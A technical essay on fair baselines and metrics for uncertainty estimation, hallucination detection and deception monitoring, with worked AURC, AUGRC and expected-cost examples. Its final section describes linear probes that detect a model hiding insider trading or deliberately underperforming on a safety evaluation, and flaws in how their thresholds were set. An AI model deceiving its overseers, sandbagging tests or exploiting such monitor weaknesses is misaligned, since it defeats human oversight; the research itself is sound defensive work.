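Selective classification already had a metric that avoids this problem. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and accepts the first one, then the first two, and so on up to all of them. At each step, the coverage is the share of answers accepted, and the risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, the AURC, is the average risk over all steps, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies the same formula to language models.

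If three of ten answers are wrong, a good ranking puts those three last. The risk is 0 for the first seven steps, then 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10. These add up to 0.647, and dividing by the ten steps gives an AURC of 0.065. A reversed ranking puts the errors first, so the risk starts at 1 and falls to 3/10 only at the last step.

If every answer has the same confidence, the answers can't be ranked. *ShiftGuard* (2026) handles ties by using the risk expected if the tied answers were in random order. Here the expected risk is 0.3 at every step, so the AURC is also 0.3, which is the model's error rate.

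| Ranking | Places of the wrong answers | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8, 9, 10 | 1 | 0.065 |
| Constant | all tied | 0.5 | 0.300 |
| Reversed | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.629 |
| Example model before the new training | 5, 7, 8 | 0.67 | 0.166 |
| Example model after the new training | 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.96 | 0.197 |

The last two rows show why Jaeger and colleagues preferred the AURC. When the model makes two more mistakes, the AURC gets worse but the AUROC improves.

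The result in the constant row depends on the software. Jaeger and colleagues found that one existing program treated tied answers as if they had an order. For the constant confidence above, such a program could return anything from 0.065 to 0.629, depending on how the answers are arranged in the file. Another program let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage that a method could reach. This favours methods that give many answers the same top confidence, and a constant baseline gives every answer the same confidence.

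Even without ties, two programs can compute different AURCs for the same ranking. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the range covered. This gives the good ranking an AURC of 0.055 instead of 0.065. The difference shrinks as the test set grows, but it is a reason not to copy a baseline's AURC from another paper.

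### What the 2022 study found

Jaeger and colleagues used the AURC to compare 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. The simplest was the softmax score, the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class. They tested each score on ordinary images and, depending on the dataset, on corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of familiar classes and entirely new classes. These are some of the results for ordinary images, with a convolutional network as the classifier and the AURC multiplied by 1,000:

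| Dataset | Softmax | Softmax with dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
| BREEDS (everyday objects and animals) | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 11.0 | 9.71 |
| CAMELYON (tissue slides) | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
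| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 5.68 | 7.27 |

"Softmax with dropout" averages the probabilities over 50 runs in which the network randomly switches off some of its units. The last three columns show methods that earlier papers proposed as improvements. Jaeger and colleagues call the softmax score the best method overall. The tissue slides are a clear exception, although results on that dataset varied a lot between training runs. Some other scores also did better when the images came from an entirely different dataset.

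Whether ConfidNet or softmax with dropout ranks higher depends on the metric. The paper that introduced ConfidNet reported that it had the higher AUROC on both CIFAR datasets, and Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result. But dropout averaging also makes the classifier more accurate, and softmax with dropout has the better AURC.

They also found that rounding often made the softmax baseline weaker than it should have been. When a classifier's top probability is very close to 1, the computer rounds it to exactly 1. All the predictions rounded this way are tied, so they can't be ranked against each other. For a vision transformer, a newer kind of classifier, on CIFAR-10, the baseline's AUROC was 0.69 with 16-bit numbers, 0.86 with the default 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. A new method could beat the 32-bit baseline by nine points just because of the rounding.

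This 2022 result is about image classifiers and doesn't show that the equivalent score is best for language models. Other studies of classifiers largely agree with it. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine scores on six medical datasets and found that none consistently beat softmax. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables. The average softmax score of several networks always ranked first on error rate, but 8 to 14 methods were statistically tied at the top, so the paper declares no clear winner.

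*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) combines softmax with a measure of how unusual an image is for its predicted class. The combined score matched or beat softmax alone in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images.

### Should accuracy count?

Jaeger and colleagues recommend risk-coverage curves because they reflect a model's accuracy as well as the quality of its confidence scores. Bernhardt and colleagues object to the curves for the same reason. A group of networks is usually more accurate than a single one, so its curve is lower even if its confidence scores are no better at finding errors. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore report the AUROC and the false-positive rate at an 80% detection rate.

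Both sides have a point. AUROC is a fair way to compare scores that rate the same predictions, because accuracy is then the same for all of them. But if each method makes its own predictions, someone choosing a system needs to know how many errors will go undetected, which also depends on accuracy.

Shin and Kim try to remove the effect of accuracy from the AURC by subtracting the value that a perfect ranking of the same predictions would achieve. This is reasonable in their study because they compare scores for the same frozen classifiers, but accuracy would affect the comparison again if the classifiers differed. In the example with ten answers, this "excess AURC" falls from 0.101 to 0.020 when the model makes two more mistakes.

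### From AURC to AUGRC

A team that included several of the same researchers later published a correction, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024). It showed that the AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. At the first step only one answer has been accepted, so if it is wrong, the risk is 100%. Moving a wrong answer from first to second place out of ten lowers the AURC by 0.1, but moving it from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011.

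Their replacement, the AUGRC (area under the generalised risk-coverage curve), divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all answers rather than by the number accepted so far. Every step down the ranking then counts the same, 0.01 in this example. The AUGRC is the share of all cases that are undetected errors, averaged over all thresholds. For a model with accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

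The first term shrinks as the ranking improves, and the second is the part that no ranking can remove. A constant confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, and the formula then simplifies to half the error rate. The table compares three rankings of ten answers with three errors:

| Places of the wrong answers | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 8 | 0.67 | 0.166 | 0.115 |
| 1, 9, 10 | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
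| all tied | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.150 |

The second ranking puts two of the three errors in the last two places, yet its AURC is worse than that of a constant confidence score. A baseline with no usable confidence could therefore beat an informative method on AURC because the informative method made one high-confidence error.

Something similar happened with real data from CIFAR-10, where the Deep Gamblers score had a more accurate classifier and a better ranking than one of the dropout scores, but a worse AURC. Traub and colleagues traced this to a few of the Deep Gamblers classifier's 446 errors that were made with very high confidence. Those images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so the AURC was partly measuring faults in the dataset. When they ranked the 13 scores by AUGRC instead, the top three changed on five of the six datasets.

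Anyone can calculate the AUGRC from a table that gives accuracy and AUROC. These are the values for the HotpotQA results of RLCR, the method that trains a language model to state its confidence, and RLVR, its baseline:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.185 |
| RLVR + cross-entropy classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.148 |
| RLVR + answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.134 |
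| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.145 |

RLCR is clearly better than RLVR's constant confidence, slightly better than RLVR with the classifier, and slightly worse than RLVR with answer probability. The differences among the last three rows are about the size of the margins of error. In the other domains RLCR is clearly ahead, with an average AUGRC over six datasets of roughly 0.17, against 0.21 for the best estimator. The AUGRC ignores calibration, so it suits a user who wants to know which answers to check first. The Brier score is also useful when a user needs answers given with 80% confidence to be correct 80% of the time.

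### Detectors that return only yes or no

A detector that returns flags without scores has a single operating point. The simplest fair comparison gives both methods the same false-positive rate and compares their detection rates. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on detecting when new data differ from the data a model was given, sets each baseline's threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of ordinary batches, then measures how many of the unusual batches it catches.

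A baseline that doesn't produce a score has no threshold to adjust, but the new method usually has one. The evaluator can measure the baseline's false-positive rate, set the new method's threshold to match it, and compare detection rates. Matching the rates closely requires enough harmless cases. The SafetyDrift test has 34, so each false alarm changes the rate by about three percentage points.

It is tempting to calculate an AUROC for the yes-or-no detector instead, because most software will return one. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, works out what that number means. Let d be the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. In a random pair of one bad and one harmless case, the detector flags only the bad one with probability d(1 − f), which counts as a win. It flags both or neither with probability df + (1 − d)(1 − f), which is a tie and counts as half a win.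 The total simplifies to

AUROC = (d + 1 − f)/2.

This is the same as balanced accuracy, which is 0.85 for a detector that catches 80% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

Suppose this detector has an internal score, and the evaluator can also set it to a strict threshold (50% detection, 2% false positives) or a loose one (95% and 30%). With all three thresholds, its AUROC is 0.91, six points higher than when the evaluator sees only its flags. A paper that compared a new scored method with a two-verdict baseline could report that gap as progress, even if the two methods performed identically at the baseline's operating point.

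Part of the gap reflects a real advantage, since a user who can tolerate only 2% false positives can adjust a scored detector but not a yes-or-no detector. But the AUROC also includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial, notes that two classifiers with the same AUROC can perform differently at the threshold that matters. Muschelli recommends comparing the yes-or-no method's detection and false-positive rates with those of the scored method at its best threshold.

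The treatment of ties also affects the AUROC. In Muschelli's example, a test has a detection rate of 59% and a false-positive rate of 38%. Most software gives an AUROC of 0.60. One command in the statistics program Stata counts ties as losses and gives 0.36, which looks worse than guessing, while another Stata command gives 0.60.

A comparison also needs a rule for verdicts that only some methods can give. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares seven safety classifiers, some of which can call a response "disputed" as well as safe or unsafe. It scores those classifiers twice, counting "disputed" as safe the first time and as unsafe the second. This gives them two operating points, and a two-verdict classifier is not penalized for having only one. The same method would work for AgentTrust's "warn" verdict.

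### Putting a price on each mistake

Matching rates doesn't work if neither detector has an adjustable threshold. One might catch more bad cases while the other raises fewer false alarms, and the choice then depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) recommends expected cost, which is standard in research on speaker and spoken-language recognition but rare elsewhere in machine learning. The evaluator assigns a cost to each combination of true label and decision, then averages the costs over all cases.

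For the invented monitor, take the 1,000 transcripts of which 50 are harmful. The monitor misses 5 of these and raises 76 false alarms. The ordinary chatbot, with its 84% detection rate, misses 8 and also raises 76. The table gives total costs, with a false alarm costing 1:

| Cost of a miss | Monitor | Chatbot | Flag nothing | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 84 | 50 | 950 |
| 5 | 101 | 116 | 250 | 950 |
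| 20 | 176 | 236 | 1,000 | 950 |

If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the company is better off without either detector. The monitor becomes worth using once a miss costs about 1.7 times as much as a false alarm. Ferrer suggests dividing each method's cost by that of the better constant rule. A score above 1 is then worse than deciding without looking at the cases. At a miss cost of 20, the monitor scores 176/950, or 0.19.

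Other metrics have built-in weights for each kind of mistake, which their users may not have noticed. Accuracy weights both kinds equally. Ferrer shows that balanced accuracy weights each mistake in inverse proportion to how common the example's true class is. With 50 harmful transcripts and 950 harmless ones, a miss therefore counts 19 times as much as a false alarm. The AUROC of a single operating point uses the same weighting as balanced accuracy.

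The evaluator can also replace the test set's share of bad cases with the share expected in real use. If only one transcript in 1,000 were harmful, the monitor would raise about 89 false alarms for every harmful transcript it caught. The monitor would be worth using only if a miss were at least about 89 times as bad as a false alarm.

Expected cost can also include decisions that match neither label, such as sending a transcript to a person. Suppose another monitor blocks 40 of the 50 harmful transcripts, refers 8 and misses 2, while it blocks 20 harmless ones and refers 100. If a miss costs as much as 20 false alarms, this monitor's total cost is 60 false alarms plus 108 reviews. That is lower than the two-verdict monitor's 176 if a review costs less than about 1.07 false alarms. The third verdict is credited for the cost it saves, not for being one of the labels.

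The weakness of this approach is that an author could choose penalties that favour the new method. Reporting results under several penalties, as in the table above, makes that harder. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the penalties for 15,000 questions. They had language models judge where a mistake would do most harm, and people checked a sample. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini had the better overall score (0.82 against 0.73). It was more cautious where mistakes would do more harm, and it also declined far more of the questions that had no proper answer. Those questions make up half of the test, so the result depends on how many of them were included as well as on the penalties.

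### What a common scale cannot do

All of these scales rank what the methods output. If a model gives no confidence, its AURC equals its error rate and its AUGRC equals half its error rate. If a system has no monitor, its expected cost is the number of bad cases times the cost of a miss. The AURC cannot distinguish a model that reported 100% confidence every time from one that was never asked for its confidence.

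Evaluators can leave out methods that lack the required output, or reduce every method to an output they all share. Pugnana and colleagues left two methods out of one test because it required a movable threshold and those methods return only a decision to answer or abstain. In their main comparison, Lei and colleagues gave all 20 models a score of 1 for answering and 0 for refusing, because companies' interfaces made the models' internal confidence hard to obtain and asking the models for it might have changed their behaviour. This scoring treats the models equally but does not show how well any of them could have ranked its own answers.

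## Which estimators give a baseline a fair chance on uncertainty?

Researchers can usually obtain a confidence score from a finished model, even if it wasn't designed to give one. The main options follow, roughly in increasing order of the resources they need. A "label" here records whether one of the model's answers was correct.

| Estimator | Access | Labels | Extra computing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
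| Highest class or answer probability | Output probabilities | None | None | Probability, often too high |
| Temperature scaling | Raw outputs or a score | Enough to fit one number | Almost none | Rescaled probability |
| Stated confidence | Text | None | A few words per answer | Often a few round numbers |
| Agreement, semantic entropy | Text | None | Several more answers per question | Score in coarse steps |
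| Linear probe | Activations | Hundreds or more | Little | Probability |
| Second model that predicts correctness | Text | Usually thousands | Training and running another model | Probability |
| Ensemble | Ability to train the model | None beyond the training data | Several times the training and running cost | Averaged probability |

### Probabilities the model already computes

For an image classifier, the confidence score that takes the least computation is the softmax score, the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. This requires no extra computation by the model, but some companies' interfaces do not provide the token probabilities. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025)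 tested a suite of confidence scores on two models, but could calculate token-based scores only for Gemini 1.0 Pro because their version of GPT-3.5 did not supply the probabilities.

Multiplying the token probabilities penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a three-token answer scores 0.86 and a ten-token answer 0.60. The geometric mean removes this effect and gives both answers 0.95. The lowest token probability is another option, and it can reveal one doubtful name in an otherwise predictable sentence. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, the lowest probability had a higher F1 than the geometric mean on four of six benchmarks, while the geometric mean did better on the two with numerical answers. Testing only one version may therefore understate how useful the baseline's probabilities are.

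Models that reason before answering have a different problem. Suppose a model reaches 42 in 60% of its attempts at a problem and 36 in the rest. Once its reasoning has arrived at 42, it may give the answer "42" a probability of 0.99. That number shows how well the answer follows from the reasoning, but it leaves out any doubt about the reasoning itself. The more useful quantity is a sum over all possible lines of reasoning r:

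P(answer | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r).

Here it comes to about 0.6. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes UQAC, a method that approximates this sum. It uses the model's attention weights to trace which parts of the reasoning the answer drew on most, then adds up probabilities over a reduced set of alternatives. A simpler remedy is to have the model reason from scratch several times and count how often it reaches each answer.

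### Ranking and calibration need separate repairs

Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs z by a constant T before converting them to probabilities, as described in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023):

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A T above 1 lowers the highest probability, and a T below 1 raises it. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), researchers choose the T that makes the correct labels of held-out data most likely, and accuracy does not change. The model's prediction stays the same because its largest output is still the largest. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that temperature scaling was the simplest and fastest of the methods it tested, and often the most effective.

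With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap d between the two raw outputs and equals 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)). Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with a gap of 4, of which 88 are right, and 100 with a gap of 2, of which 73 are right:

| | Confidence at gap 4 | Confidence at gap 2 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 (unscaled) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.168 | 0.62 |
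| T = 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.151 | 0.62 |

Scaling almost eliminates the calibration error. The AUROC stays at 0.62 because the first hundred predictions still have the higher confidence. To improve the ranking, a researcher needs new information about which predictions are wrong, such as more samples from the model.

This is why a baseline with good ranking but poor calibration, like RLVR's answer probabilities, needs only rescaling. If a baseline gives the same confidence every time, rescaling can only change that confidence to the base rate. Rescaling also cannot separate an easy question from a doubtful one when early commitment in the reasoning has given both an answer probability of 0.99.

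With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how some cases rank by confidence, because changing the temperature affects a case with one strong rival class differently from a case with several weak ones. Any strictly increasing function of a single score keeps the order. One common choice is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from the score to the chance of being correct.

Kang and colleagues also list min-max normalisation, which rescales scores to between 0 and 1, as a form of calibration. But a rescaled score is not necessarily a probability, so an evaluator who calculates ECE from it penalises the baseline for a scale the evaluator chose.

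A fitted rescaling works best on data similar to the data used to fit it. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) fitted T on ordinary images and then distorted the test images in 16 ways at five strengths. The ECE was low on the original and mildly distorted images but rose significantly as the distortion increased. When they randomly replaced some input categories in a test on advertising clicks, the scaled probabilities had a worse Brier score than the unscaled ones. If a new method is supposed to work in unfamiliar domains, researchers should fit the baseline's rescaling in one domain and test both methods in another.

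### Asking the model, once or many times

Asking a model how confident it is requires no labels and no special access. However, the confidence scores it states often take only a few values, which creates ties, and they may have little to do with accuracy. P(True) is a finer-grained version that uses the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. This again requires token probabilities.

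Sampling avoids relying on what the model reports about itself. The evaluator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and measures how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy first groups answers with the same meaning, usually with a small model that checks whether two answers imply each other. In the version that Bouchard and Chauhan used, P(C) is the share of answers in group C:

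SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C).

Entropy can be turned into a confidence by dividing it by its largest possible value, the logarithm of the number of answers, and subtracting the result from 1. Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and answers Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. The entropy is 0.80, its maximum is log 10 = 2.30, and the confidence is 1 − 0.80/2.30 = 0.65.

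That 0.65 applies to the question as a whole, so it is the same whether the answer under test is Canberra or Melbourne. A simple agreement rate distinguishes the two, because six of the other nine answers match a Canberra answer and none match the Melbourne one. Both methods fail when a model has learned something false and repeats it every time.

Bouchard and Chauhan compared these scores on 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, with 15 extra answers per question. Scores based on sampling or token probabilities generally did better than prompted judges. The largest gap they highlight was on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 and the best judge had 0.51.

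The judges were at a disadvantage because they had to reply with only "correct", "incorrect" or "I am not sure". This limited their scores to three possible values and prevented them from working through the arithmetic. Bouchard and Chauhan acknowledge that newer models or other prompts might make better judges.

The F1 results on SVAMP also exaggerate the gap. With correct answers as the positive class, semantic entropy reached 0.89 and the best judge 0.60. Gemini answered about 70% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would give an F1 of 2 × 0.7/(1 + 0.7) = 0.82, only 0.07 below semantic entropy. Bouchard and Chauhan tuned each score's threshold for F1, but their search evidently did not include a threshold at which the judge accepts everything.

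### Training something to predict errors

If the evaluator has labels and access to the model's activations, a linear probe is cheap to train and run. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether it beats the probabilities that a model produces anyway. They asked seven small models 500 trivia questions, trained probes to predict which answers were wrong, and compared them with length-normalised answer probability. These are the AUROC values:

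| Model | Parameters | Probe | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Answer probability did better than the probes with the five larger models, even though each probe result is the best of five positions in the text. The largest gap in the results is 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B, although the abstract gives it as 0.157.

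The probe can work before the model has written anything, an advantage that these AUROC values do not show. For Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC at that point was 0.630. That is a weak signal, but a system could use it to decide whether to look up a source before answering.

The probes may have done poorly because each trained on only about 400 answers, and for Pythia-160M fewer than 40 of those were correct. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on activations, was among the best methods. Roy and colleagues gained only about 1% when they replaced their linear probe with a small neural network, so the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from the data or the models.

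A second model can be trained to predict correctness from just the question and the answer. It needs no access to activations, so it also works with closed models. But it may learn only what wrong answers look like on one dataset, as the classifiers did in the RLCR experiments. LARS, another trained method, scores an answer from its tokens and their probabilities.

Kang and colleagues compared 16 estimators on trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and long biographies. These are some of the AUROC values:

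| Estimator | Llama-3 8B: trivia | Mathematics | Biographies | GPT-4o-mini: trivia | Mathematics | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARS (trained) | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.677 | 0.852 | 0.840 | 0.640 |
| SAPLMA (trained) | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 | – | – | – |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.813 | 0.735 | 0.681 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.670 | 0.772 | 0.833 | 0.658 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 | 0.836 | 0.652 | 0.717 |

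The dashes mark a method that needs activations, which GPT-4o-mini does not provide.

The trained methods did well on short answers but lost their lead on biographies, where stated confidence was the best of all 16 estimators for both models. With GPT-4o-mini on mathematics, a new method with an AUROC of 0.75 would beat stated confidence by about ten points and lose to P(True) by eight. If a comparison includes only one estimator, the same method can therefore look like a clear success or a failure, depending on which one the author chose.

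Kang and colleagues' comparison omits plain answer probability, the score that takes the least compute. The models in these comparisons are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the estimators might now rank differently.

### Several networks, or one that imitates them

An ensemble trains the same kind of network several times from different random starting points and averages the probabilities. Where the networks disagree, the average is less confident. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles of ten networks were the best method overall on changed data. A single network with twice as many filters was no better than the ordinary one on moderate to strong distortions, so the gain did not come from size alone. Five networks gave most of the improvement, but they take five times as much computation to train and run as one, which is rarely practical for a large language model.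 The networks in an ensemble can also all make the same mistake.

Evidential deep learning is designed to get similar information from one network. For each case, the network outputs a positive number αᵢ for every class. The share αᵢ/Σα is the predicted probability of class i, and the total Σα is supposed to measure how much evidence supports the prediction. The total should be low when the network was trained on little data relevant to the case.

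Shen, Ryu and colleagues, in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, a 2024 re-examination, proved that common versions of the method do not measure this. With the usual settings, training pushes the outputs towards

αᵢ = 1 + ηᵢ/λ,

where ηᵢ is the true probability of class i and λ is a tuning setting that the researcher chooses. Take a case with two classes whose true probabilities are 90% and 10%. With λ = 0.01, the target is (91, 11), a total of 102. With λ = 1, it is (1.9, 1.1), a total of 3. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, so more data would not raise the total once the network has reached its target.

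Shen and colleagues' proof describes an ideal network, but their experiments on real ones agreed with it. They trained four versions of the method on varying numbers of photographs from CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose with more data, but the reported uncertainty due to lack of knowledge stayed almost constant.

The scores can still be useful for finding errors. Shen and colleagues also tested single networks that learn to imitate 100 separately trained ones, which they call distillation. The table shows results on CIFAR-100, with the highest class probability as the confidence. The AUGRC, for which lower is better, is calculated from the other two columns:

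| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential method | 62.9% | 0.849 | 0.104 |
| Fisher-EDL, a later version | 55.9% | 0.861 | 0.132 |
| Distilled from an ensemble | 65.0% | 0.853 | 0.095 |
| Distilled from networks trained on different subsets | 65.4% | 0.857 | 0.092 |

Fisher-EDL has the highest AUROC but the worst AUGRC, because it makes many more mistakes. The distilled networks have the best AUGRC, but they require training 100 other networks first.

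Shen and colleagues compare the evidential methods with each other and with distillation, but not with an ordinary network's highest class probability. Their results therefore don't show whether any evidential method beats that score, which needs no extra training and was the best overall in the image-classifier benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues.

### Is the detector only measuring length?

Language models often write more when they are wrong, so counting words can be a surprisingly good detector of hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared length with established detectors on three question-answering datasets. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. These are the average AUROC values:

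| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Perplexity ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean of their token probabilities, and EigenScore measures how much the model's activations differ between sampled answers. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy on average beat all three length measures with both models, although the paper describes length as rivalling or exceeding detectors like semantic entropy. Several other detectors did not beat all three. The study also counted refusals as hallucinations, which may explain part of the result, because a sentence declining to answer is usually longer than a two-word answer.

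The grading method can make the length effect much worse. Many papers use ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and tends to mark long answers wrong even when they are right. A detector that also gives long answers low confidence then gets credit for flagging correct answers as errors.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that such a shared bias systematically distorts the AUROC. Grading errors unrelated to the detector's scores only add noise and, at worst, pull the AUROC towards 0.5.

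In *The Illusion of Progress*, Mistral's perplexity on one dataset had an AUROC of 0.852 when ROUGE graded the answers and 0.584 when GPT-4o-mini did. This is a 31% drop, although the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. Repeating sentences in the answers added no information but raised the ROUGE-based AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of grading answers. Answer length was competitive under word-overlap grading but came last when a language model graded the answers. This only partly conflicts with *The Illusion of Progress*. Santilli and colleagues used the length of a single answer, which was also the weakest detector for Llama in the table above. The better results in that table came from the average length or the variation in length over several answers, which also reflect how the answers differ. The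 disagreement remains for Mistral, since the length of one answer beat perplexity by almost six points.

Length can be a much stronger cue to hallucination when answers are long. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, 97% of the longest fifth of answers contained a hallucination, compared with 35% of the second-shortest fifth. A predictor fitted on length alone had an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence and two facts about the query raised it to 0.858. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) also reports good results for length, in a comparison meant to introduce a new detector.

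One way to check for this problem is to compare detectors on answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) split its test cases into four equal groups by length. In every group, the AUROC of its detector, the Latent Critic, was 0.012 to 0.072 higher than that of a prompted judge. Length therefore cannot explain the whole lead, although the margins of error overlap in some groups. The longest tenth contained only 31 cases, too few to separate the two methods.

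### The rows an uncertainty paper needs

The right set of baselines depends on what the researchers can access. Each level in this table for language models includes all the rows above it:

| Access to the model | Minimum rows |
|---|---|
| Text only | Base-rate constant, answer length, stated confidence, agreement or semantic entropy, and a second model if labels are available |
| Token probabilities | Answer probability (geometric mean and lowest token), P(True) |
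| Activations | Linear probe |
| Ability to retrain | Ensemble of about five, if affordable |

For an image classifier, the equivalent is the base-rate constant, the highest class probability with and without temperature scaling, and an ensemble.

Every score, including the new method's own, needs a rescaling fitted on the same held-out labels. The paper can then report the AUROC and the Brier score for every row. If the new method trained on 20,000 labelled answers, the probe and the second model should have the same 20,000. The paper should also give the number of extra answers or models each row required, because a method that matches semantic entropy's AUROC with one answer instead of 16 is useful.

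With this many baselines, the highest test-set score may be partly due to luck. Researchers can avoid this by picking the strongest baseline on held-out data and measuring the headline gain against it, while still reporting the other baselines' results.

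## Which detectors give a fair comparison for deception and other hidden failures?

When a paper measures how well a method flags deception, concealed failures or harmful intent, an unmonitored model gives the evaluator nothing to score. Researchers can easily add a detector by training a probe or prompting a judge. Either one produces a score for every case, but the score may measure something other than deception.

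### How a deception probe works

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, built a probe that several later papers use as a baseline. They fed each simple factual statement to Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The statement ("The blue whale is the...") was the same both times, so only the instruction could cause a difference in the activations.

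The probe is a logistic regression. It takes the activations h at one token and computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Training picks the weights w and the constant b so that p is close to 1 after the deceptive instruction and close to 0 after the honest one. The training data omit the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe cannot simply learn whether the finished statement is true, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*. The score for a new reply is the average over its tokens. To decide which replies to flag, the researchers run the probe on replies from ordinary chat and choose the threshold that only 1% of them exceed.

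Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on cases where the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, and caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies at the chosen threshold. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

The detection rate depends heavily on how the threshold is set. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code took the 99th percentile over tokens from all the chat replies, instead of over the replies' average scores. A short reply with a high average hardly affects the percentile over tokens, but it still counts as one false alarm. When the threshold was computed from reply averages, as the paper describes, the detection rate on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have allowed more than 1%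 false alarms.

Even a correctly set threshold guarantees a 1% false-positive rate only on ordinary chat. Gupta and colleagues ran the same probes on honest text that resembles deception, such as sarcasm and recital, and often found high rates.

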